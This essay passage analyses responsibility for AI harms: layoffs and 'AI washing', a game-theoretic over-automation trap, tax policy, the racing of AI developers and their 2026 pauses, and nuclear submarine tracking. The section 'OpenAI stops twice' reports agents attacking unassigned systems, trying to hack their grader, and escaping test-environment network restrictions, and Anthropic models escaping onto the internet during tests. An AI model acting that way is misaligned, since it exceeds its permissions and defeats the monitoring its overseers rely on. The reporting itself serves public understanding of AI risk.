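*Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) describes "AI washing", in which executives attribute job cuts to AI efficiency because investors prefer that to other explanations. Amazon's statements show how unreliable such attributions can be. When the company cut 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, it stressed in a memo to staff how transformative AI was. Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told analysts that the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least not yet, and attributed them to culture.

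Since March 2025, New York has asked employers to tick a box on their official layoff notices if automation contributed to the layoffs. By early 2026, more than a hundred employers had filed notices, and none had ticked the box. Companies may be more careful on a legal form than in a press release, or none may have wanted to be first.

### Why every firm might automate too much

Even if AI has caused few layoffs so far, competition could force companies into many more. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models how this could happen to firms that are fully aware of the danger.

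Suppose two firms each employ 100 people at $60,000 a year, and AI can do each job for $30,000. If neither firm automates, each makes a $5 million profit. Every worker who loses a job spends $40,000 a year less on the two firms' products, and the firms share that loss equally.

A firm that automates all its jobs saves $3 million. Its former workers spend $4 million less, but the firm loses only $2 million of that revenue, and the other firm loses the rest.

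| | Firm B keeps its workers | Firm B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps its workers** | A earns $5m, B earns $5m | A earns $3m, B earns $6m |
| **Firm A automates** | A earns $6m, B earns $3m | A earns $4m, B earns $4m |

If B keeps its workers, A earns $6 million by automating and $5 million by holding back. If B automates, A earns $4 million by automating and $3 million by holding back. Whatever B does, A earns $1 million more by automating, and the same is true of B. So both automate and earn $4 million each, when they could have earned $5 million each if both had held back, and 200 people lose their jobs. A promise to hold back would not help, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

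In general, let *s* be the saving from automating a job, *ℓ* the spending lost when a worker loses that job, and *N* the number of firms. Each firm's share of the lost spending is only *ℓ*/*N*, so a firm automates if *s* is greater than *ℓ*/*N*. But if *s* is less than *ℓ*, all the firms lose when they all automate. With two firms, the trap exists when the saving is between half the lost spending and all of it. Here the $30,000 saving is between $20,000 and $40,000.

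In the fuller model, each further job is harder to automate than the last, so firms automate only some of them. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, many firms compete, AI costs 30 per cent of a wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost pay. Firms then automate twice as many jobs as would maximise their joint profits. Putting those figures into the paper's profit formula shows that competition eliminates the owners' whole gain, leaving them with the same profit as if they had automated nothing.

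### What the result depends on

The trap arises only if displaced workers stay poorer. If they move into better-paid jobs, their spending rises, but each firm gets only part of the benefit, so firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think such moves are unlikely, because workers displaced in the past had large and lasting earnings losses.

The model also assumes that workers spend a lot on the products of the firms that dismiss them. That might be true of a company town, but a former call-centre worker buys very little business software. The assumption is more plausible for the economy as a whole, where every company's customers are somebody's employees. But a central bank could then cut interest rates to support spending, and the model doesn't include one.

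The price of AI also matters. If AI did each job in the two-firm example for $10,000, the firms would save $50,000 per job, and each would earn $6 million when both automated. The workers would still lose their jobs, but the owners would no longer be trapped. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are more pessimistic about better AI because they also consider AI that produces more than the worker it replaces. Each firm then automates further, hoping to take customers from its rivals, and the gains cancel out when they all do it.

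A monopolist bears the whole loss of spending caused by its layoffs, so it has no reason to automate too much. The model therefore predicts that over-automation will be worst in industries with many small competitors, but the best-known AI layoffs have been at large technology companies. The paper acknowledges that AI has not yet displaced enough workers for falling profits to reveal the trap.

Executives have less of an excuse in this game than they seem to. If A keeps its workers, their 100 jobs survive, because B can automate only its own jobs. A's choice therefore matters more than in the cases where someone else would replace an actor who refused. A's better excuse is that holding back while B automates reduces its profit from $4 million to $3 million. If B could also use AI to undercut A and take its customers, A might have to dismiss those workers later anyway.

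### Block, Salesforce and Commonwealth Bank

The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that within a year "the majority of companies will reach the same conclusion" (quoted in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas). After nine months, his prediction looked doubtful. Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026) reported that Goldman still expected a wave of AI layoffs, but later.

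Block was not in financial trouble. Dorsey told staff that the business was strong and its gross profit was growing, and the share price jumped after the announcement. The company employed fewer than 4,000 people at the end of 2019, so Dorsey may have been correcting years of rapid hiring as well as responding to AI. He wrote that he had considered gradual cuts but rejected them because repeated layoffs damage morale.

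Dorsey made an identifiable decision, knew that thousands of people would lose their jobs, and could have cut more slowly, which a profitable company could afford. Slower cuts would have given employees more time to find other work, though they might not have saved many jobs. But passing these tests doesn't make him culpable. On Porter and colleagues' account, blame also requires that someone fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care, and employers don't generally have a duty to keep paying for work they no longer need. If Dorsey was right about what AI could do and treated the people leaving fairly, he was responsible for the decision but not to blame for it. If the cuts mainly corrected earlier over-hiring and he cited AI because it sounded better, he could fairly be criticised for misleading people, but the job losses would not be a harm from AI.

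Salesforce, a business software company, is a harder case to interpret. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that AI agents had let him reduce customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The company had made more than $6 billion in its previous financial year. It said it had moved hundreds of the support workers into other jobs, so the reduction was not 4,000 dismissals, and redeployment was workable for at least some of them. Benioff's claim deserves extra caution because Salesforce sells the kind of AI agent he was praising.

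In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The finance workers' union said that calls were rising and that managers were having to answer phones, and it took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, just after reporting an annual profit of more than A$10 billion, the bank apologised, admitted that it had not properly considered whether it still needed the jobs, and let the workers stay.

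Of the three cases, this is the strongest for blame, although by far the smallest. The bank could have checked its call volumes before telling 45 people that a machine had replaced them, which would have saved their jobs. It had no financial pressure to hurry. Australian law also helped, because a redundancy is open to challenge if the employer still needs someone to do the job or has failed to consult as its agreements require. Most American workers have no such protection. A similar rule in the United States would let workers challenge a layoff if AI had not really replaced their jobs, while leaving employers free to cut jobs that it had.

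### How American taxes treat workers and machines

When a company pays a worker $60,000, it also pays 7.65 per cent in payroll tax, or $4,590, which it would not pay on software. The worker pays the same amount, plus income tax. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the effective tax rate on labour was between 25.5 and 33.5 per cent. The rate on equipment and software fell from about 10 per cent in the 2010s to about 5 per cent after the 2017 tax law. They calculated that taxing labour and capital optimally would raise employment by about 4 per cent and reduce automation. These figures come from a model of the whole economy and predate generative AI.

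Part of the difference comes from depreciation. A company deducts wages from its taxable profit in the year it pays them, but normally spreads the deduction for equipment over several years. The 2017 law temporarily let companies deduct the full cost of equipment at once. The share they could deduct immediately was due to fall to 40 per cent for most of 2025, 20 per cent in 2026 and nothing in 2027. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, permanently restored the full write-off. It also let companies immediately deduct the cost of developing software in the United States, much of which is engineers' pay, so the law did not favour only equipment.

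A company that buys $1 million of servers and pays tax at 21 per cent saves $210,000 in tax if it deducts the full price at once. If it spreads the deduction evenly over five years, starting immediately, the tax saving is worth about $181,000 today at an interest rate of 8 per cent. Deducting the full price at once is therefore worth about $29,000 more, or 3 per cent of the price. A firm that rents AI by subscription gains nothing directly, because it could always deduct the fee at once, though its supplier may pass on some of the saving.

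Neither such sums nor abolishing the employer's payroll tax would have saved a $60,000 job that AI can do for $30,000. But removing that tax could save a job that AI can do for $62,000, because the worker would then cost $60,000 instead of $64,590. Taxes matter most when automation saves the employer little, which is also when society gains least from replacing the worker.

There is also good evidence that write-offs do not lead companies to replace workers. In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, Mark Curtis, Daniel Garrett and colleagues compared American factories that benefited more from earlier write-offs with those that benefited less. The factories that benefited more bought more equipment and hired more people, because lower costs let them expand. AI may substitute for office workers more directly than those machines did for factory workers, but lawmakers in 2025 had reasonable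 grounds to expect the write-off to create jobs.

Congress could have let the write-off shrink, as existing law provided. Instead, the Senate passed the new law by 51 votes to 50, with Vice-President JD Vance breaking the tie. Members had the five-year-old warning from Acemoglu and his colleagues, but they also had evidence against it. The write-off probably had little effect on whether companies replaced workers with AI, so it is a weak basis for blaming those who voted for it.

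### Protecting the people who never get hired

American employers with 100 or more workers must usually give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Notice gives people time to look for work, but it doesn't stop the layoff or help people the company never hired.

Stronger protection against dismissal has the same gap. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market with 250 jobs, in which AI workers cost 70 per cent of a human wage. Human employment falls by 12.2 workers on average. It still falls by 5 when dismissals are banned, because AI workers fill some of the openings that would have gone to people. The numbers depend on the simulation's design, but the remaining loss resembles the one in the payroll data.

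Something similar happened with industrial robots in Germany. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that manufacturers mostly kept their existing workers, often in new roles, and hired fewer young people. New service jobs offset the lost factory jobs. In the United States, *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points. German labour rules may explain part of the difference, but Germany also exports far more manufactured goods relative to its size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of those rules.

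Retraining can help people who have already lost a job. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) studied an American programme for workers displaced by foreign trade, and found that participants earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who got no help. In the two-firm example, if retraining reduced the spending lost with each job from $40,000 to $25,000, both firms would earn $5.5 million when both automated, and the trap would disappear. The programme never covered automation, and in July 2022 Congress let its authority to accept new groups of workers lapse. Extending the programme was a workable alternative with measured benefits, so the failure to extend it is a better reason to criticise Congress than the write-off is.

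Young people who can't get a first job would not have qualified for that programme. The structural description fits best here, because the loss comes from thousands of managers who each decide not to advertise a post, often without thinking about AI's effect on a generation. Few of them would pass the knowledge test. Lawmakers could hardly have known about the gap either when they voted on the tax law, since *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* first documented it a month later. They have been warned since then, but the warning is still not proof that AI is the cause.

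Lawmakers could make it cheaper to hire young people. From 2007, Sweden roughly halved its 31 per cent payroll tax for workers under about 26. Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim (2019) found that the share of young people in work rose by 2 to 3 percentage points. The tax cut was an expensive way to create jobs because most of the money went to employers for young people they would have hired anyway. The cut was about twice as large as the entire American employer payroll tax, so Congress would have to subsidise companies to match it.

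## Could the leaders of AI companies have chosen not to race?

Leaders of AI companies describe a trap much like the one that may push employers to automate. They say competition makes every developer spend less time on safety than it would like, and that a developer that slows down alone lets a rival that may be less careful take the lead. If both claims are true, no single chief executive could have done much about the race.

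The harm is harder to establish than in the earlier cases. Facebook exposed the data of real users, whereas the main complaint against AI developers is that they have raised the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened, by an amount nobody can measure. The best evidence on whether other choices would have reduced that increase comes from the few occasions when a developer held back, because they show whether its rivals rushed ahead.

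### How racing can make developers less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race to build powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.7 and team B 0.5. If B takes no precautions, A can win only by keeping its safety level below 0.2, so the chance of disaster is more than 80 per cent. If B raises its safety level to 0.3, A can win with a safety level of almost 0.5, so B's caution lowers the chance of disaster to about 50 per cent even though B loses. But if A drops out while B takes no precautions, B wins and disaster is certain, so A can say it has to race.

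The model assumes that only the winner's system is dangerous. By 2026 several companies were running powerful AI systems at once, and each system added its own risk.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks more acute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic expected these figures to change if developers coordinated on pace, so it was evidently doing some things it would not do without rivals.

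### Why OpenAI and Anthropic began building AI

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he accused Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, of abandoning its charitable purpose.

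Musk gave a similar reason when the case went to trial in 2026. According to Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026), he testified that he had once asked Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived. This is Musk's own account of a private conversation, and he now runs a competing AI company. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported OpenAI's argument that he sued because he could not have sole control of it. The jury found that he had sued too late, which ended the case before jurors could weigh the merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*.

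OpenAI's founders knew of the risk, since it was one of their reasons for starting OpenAI. They could have funded AI safety research instead, which did not require building a rival to Google. Musk had given $10 million for such research in January 2015. He later put $38 million into OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. It is much less clear that staying out would have made the world safer, because Google would have continued its own work.

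Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he thought developers' choices could change the size of the risk. He hoped a careful company would set off a "race to the top", in which rivals copied its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

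This argument works only if the careful company has a large influence on its rivals. Suppose that a rival's systems carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and the careful company's carry an independent 5 per cent risk. If the careful company stays out, the total risk is 10 per cent. If it joins in and influences nobody, the total rises to 14.5 per cent. To bring the total back to 10 per cent, its example must cut the rival's risk by nearly half, to about 5.3 per cent.

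Amodei says the influence is very strong but offers no estimate. Some evidence supports him. After Anthropic published its safety framework in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their own, and such documents later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes. But the spread of these frameworks is far from showing that the influence could halve a risk.

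### ChatGPT and the replies from Google and Microsoft

In 2022, two of OpenAI's main rivals were holding back AI models they had already built. Google had demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but had not opened it to the general public. Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, as the company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023).

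OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic (2023) that OpenAI's leaders had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and hurried to release their own. If so, they were racing against a company that had chosen to wait, and they overestimated how soon a rival would release a chatbot if OpenAI held back.

Other companies, including Meta, had public chatbots by then, so a good one would probably have appeared within a year or so anyway. OpenAI also did not foresee what would follow. According to The Atlantic, staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. Helen Toner, a director at the time, later said that nobody had asked the board about the release and that it learned of it from Twitter, so by her account the directors could not have stopped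 it.

The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". It also saw a presentation in which the company proposed to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in releasing AI products. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. In April, Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, had overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team said Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone and that a group of senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch. Google faced real competition by then, but people inside the company had apparently proposed waiting.

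Microsoft is the clearest example of a company that wanted a race. In a June 2019 email that became public in the Google search case, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told the chief executive, Satya Nadella, that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the next month. When it added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine in February 2023, Nadella announced that "the race starts today". He told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance".

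Nadella had good commercial reasons to race, since Bing had little market share to lose. But he was trying to make Google hurry, so he can't easily blame competition for the rush. Within days, users had got the new Bing to produce threats and declarations of love, and ten days after the launch Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. Microsoft could have found and fixed much of this with longer testing. However, Google was already in a hurry, so a later launch might not have slowed the race much.

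### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models outgrew its safeguards. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. Anthropic (2026) announced a third version without this commitment on 24 February.

According to *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), the company's main reason for narrowing its pledge was that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".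 According to TIME, Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

This is the "better us than them" argument again. It is weak here because Anthropic's rivals were already training their next models, whether or not Anthropic paused. Anthropic could answer that it would have lost its influence over them by pausing, but that defense relies on the same unmeasured influence as the case for founding the company.

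The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause is most useful when competitors are pressing ahead. In the two-team model, B's caution lets A be cautious too, so a credible promise by one developer makes it easier for the others to take care, and withdrawing it makes it harder. In its defence, Anthropic announced the change openly and gave its reasons. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, many outsiders still saw a broken commitment, and some concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth anything.

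### OpenAI stops twice

Around the time of the change, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor. OpenAI did so six months later.

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading their performance. This became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face is an online library of AI models). On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

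OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. New monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored. OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

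The second pause began after another agent got around its test environment's network restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and abandoned the run where the escape happened. It resumed on 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

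OpenAI's September pause showed that a leading developer could stop its most important work without permission from a regulator or a promise from a rival. Altman and Brockman later said that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI could evidently bear this, because it still had one of the strongest public models two months later.

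Anthropic also slowed some of its work during this time. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own hacking tests and disclosed three in which its models had escaped onto the internet. It then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze part of its reinforcement learning and paused non-essential training, 北京商报 reported. Anthropic decided for itself which training was essential, and it may not have been responding to OpenAI's restraint, since it had its own incidents to deal with.

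The two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and OpenAI kept selling ChatGPT throughout. They show that a company can stop briefly after a frightening incident. No company has tried stopping for a year, and one that did could expect to lose staff, customers and investors.

### Washington withdraws two models

The US government had already shown that it could restrain a company. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing advanced models. Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Brennan Center (2026) describes a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model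 Licensing System* (2026).

For two weeks the order restricted Anthropic but not its rivals, the situation developers say they fear. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Officials had now restricted two of the leading developers at almost the same time, and neither company could have imposed such a restriction on the other.

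The order had serious faults. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it "entirely arbitrary" because officials apparently acted on a report from Amazon that a model's safeguards could be bypassed, rather than on a formal test or agreed threshold. The government's bad relationship with Anthropic also made it hard to tell whether safety was the motive. The legal basis was doubtful too. According to Harvard Law Review, the Trump administration in May 2025 rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have created an export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Just Security argues that compulsory licensing would need either an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

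The order also dealt only with who could use finished models. Anthropic could still train new ones. Most of the danger that worries Amodei, such as AI systems improving their successors faster than people can check them, arises before release. In August officials reportedly completed their framework for reviewing models but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

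### Who has the power to slow a company down

Executives who say that shareholders would never allow a slowdown have to show that shareholders could prevent one, and at Anthropic they mostly could not. Fortune (2026) reported that, under the share structure in the company's October filing to go public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and a single share held by a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. The trust's trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock. Public investors could sell their shares if Anthropic slowed down, and the company needs their money for computing power, but they could not vote its leaders out.

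Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin likewise control a majority of the votes at Google's parent company. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

OpenAI's board found in November 2023 that formal authority is not always enough to remove a chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had not accused him of racing, but a board that tried to stop a popular chief executive from racing could expect similar resistance if another company was ready to hire him and the staff.

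### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

Developers mainly reply that they need to slow down together. Amodei's plan starts with independent evaluators inside each company, a step Anthropic has accepted unilaterally. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. He warns that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging".

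American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which could well include an agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly. Good intentions may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings, but the court did not accept the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

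Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work does not need to wait for one, according to the Associated Press (2026). On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. No court has ruled on this, and executives who praise the same idea in public have not necessarily agreed to anything. The suit still suggests that the legal worry is more than an excuse.

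Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. They are right that the law leaves developers many options. Each company may slow down alone, as OpenAI did, and companies may jointly ask Congress for a law that binds them all. Antitrust law is a fair reason not to sign a private pact, but it does not prevent a company from keeping its own promise to pause.

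Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a scheme that might avoid the problem. Each developer would separately adopt the same limits, and would not pass one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limits would be defined by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 3 is on average as uncertain about the next word, or piece of a word, as if it were choosing between three equally likely ones.

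Altman and Brockman backed the idea on 30 November, writing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that "we must make deliberate choices about the kind of world we want". But as Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal but argued that the measure has serious drawbacks as a limit. It covers only the first stage of training, so a developer could stay under the limit and still make a model far more capable through reinforcement learning. Publishing the figures may also have a drawback, although no limit can work unless outsiders can check it. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the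 danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has more reason to cut corners.

### The critics' reply

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but does not trust the people in it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and Karpf replies that those supervisors matter only because the government can punish the bank.

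In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the promise the company dropped in February. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) and urged safety-minded employees to resign.

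Bengio's advice would work best if many people followed it together. A developer that lost most of its safety researchers, or could no longer recruit good ones, would have to change course or slow down. The OpenAI staff who got Altman reinstated showed how much power employees have when they act as a group. The risk is that the careful people leave and the company carries on without them. Anthropic makes the same argument about careful companies.

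### Executives, boards and the government

Few of the people in the earlier cases knew as much about the danger as the leaders of AI companies. Altman, Musk and Amodei all described it in public before or while building the technology, so they cannot claim they were unaware of it. But they did not all know how large the danger was, and Altman could hardly have predicted in 2022 what ChatGPT would set off.

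Whether the leaders could have chosen not to race depends largely on whether the alternative was to stop or to slow down. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote for OpenAI that preventing superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime. Amodei also calls stopping "infeasible and undesirable". They may be right, and no executive can fairly be blamed for failing to stop AI development worldwide. But that doesn't excuse refusing to slow down, since both companies have done so, Anthropic in 2022 and OpenAI in 2026.

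The evidence on whether slowing down helps is mixed. Anthropic's restraint in 2022 probably delayed the race very little, because OpenAI released a chatbot anyway. The safest conclusion about OpenAI's pauses in 2026 is that they made its own models less dangerous for a while and did not visibly make other companies' models more dangerous. Amodei doubts that slowing down would have achieved much in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling them. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

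On this evidence, executives deserve the most blame for decisions that sped up the race when they could have waited without losing much. Nadella's launch of the new Bing fits that description best, and Google's launch of Bard may fit it too if Bloomberg's account is right. Founding OpenAI or Anthropic is harder to condemn because the founders had a plausible theory that they would reduce the danger, though they have never shown it was correct. Anthropic's decision in February falls between these cases. Its leaders had the votes to keep the promise and knew why it mattered, but nobody can say how much a pause would have lowered the total risk.

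There is less evidence against the boards. According to Toner, OpenAI's directors did not know about ChatGPT in time to object. They could, however, have demanded earlier that managers consult them on releases. The public record does not show how the directors of Google or Microsoft discussed their companies' chatbots, so we cannot say whether they meet the knowledge test.

The government had the best alternative, because it could bind every American developer at once. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that required developers to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. Those reports would have given officials a better basis for the decisions they made in a hurry in June 2026, though reporting would not have slowed developers down.

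By September the companies were asking for rules. Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. On 29 September, during OpenAI's second pause, Trump met Musk, Brockman, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang at the White House (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but that it was voluntary. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating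 ambition* (2026).

Trump could not have written a licensing law himself, and he had some reason to fear that strict limits would help China. But he met the leaders of the main American developers together after two of them had called for a slower pace, and he could have asked Congress to make the accord's audits compulsory.

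## Who answers for AI in weapons, nuclear forces and hacking?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought structural risks were harder to control between countries than within them, because nobody has the authority to restrain competing governments the way a government can restrain competing companies. In three of their examples, nuclear forces, autonomous weapons and hacking, each side arms itself partly because it fears the other, which makes the other side more afraid. Presidents, defence ministers and generals make most of the important decisions and keep much of the evidence secret.

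### How finding submarines could start a war

Missile submarines hide in the ocean, and some land-based missiles move around on trucks, so that enough would survive an attack to strike back. Machine learning could help an enemy find them by picking out faint signals in huge amounts of sonar, radar and satellite data.

Suppose a country keeps four missile submarines at sea, and an attacker must sink all four to escape retaliation. If the attacker has an independent 50 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one, its chance of sinking all four is 6 per cent. At 80 per cent per submarine, that chance rises to 41 per cent, and at 95 per cent it rises to 81 per cent. Assuming independence likely understates the attacker's chances, because a sensor that can find one submarine can probably find the others.

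Few leaders would start a nuclear war for an 81 per cent chance of escaping retaliation, but a leader who expects war anyway is choosing between striking first and being struck first. Suppose a country suffers 100 units of harm if the enemy strikes first, 95 if it strikes first itself, and none if there is peace. Striking first then makes sense only if the leader is more than 95 per cent sure that an attack is coming. If better tracking lets the country destroy most of the enemy's weapons, striking first might bring only 60 units of harm, and the leader would need to be just over 60 per cent sure. The enemy can make the same calculation, so each side has more reason to expect an attack, and two governments that only wanted to defend themselves could end up at war.

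There is little public evidence that tracking has become this good. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Roger Bradbury and colleagues (2020), in *Transparent Oceans?*, forecast that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s, but navies will try to defeat new sensors with quieter submarines and decoys. No navy has publicly shown that it can follow all of a major rival's missile submarines, although a navy with that ability would have good reason to hide it.

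AI might raise the risk of nuclear war before the technology works. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn (2018) pointed out that governments respond to what they believe a rival can do. Falsely claiming to be able to track submarines could therefore be nearly as destabilising as having the ability.

Heads of government and their defence ministries decide whether to buy tracking systems, how many submarines to keep at sea, and whether to plan on launching missiles as soon as radar shows an attack. They have limited a destabilising technology before. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1972. Like tracking, missile defences are destabilising, because a country that can shoot down the few enemy missiles that survive its first strike has less to fear from retaliation.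 The treaty limited those defences until President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from it in 2002.

Such a treaty would be harder to write for tracking. Inspectors can't count software as easily as missile interceptors, and the sensors that find missile submarines also protect ordinary ships.

### What Biden and Xi agreed

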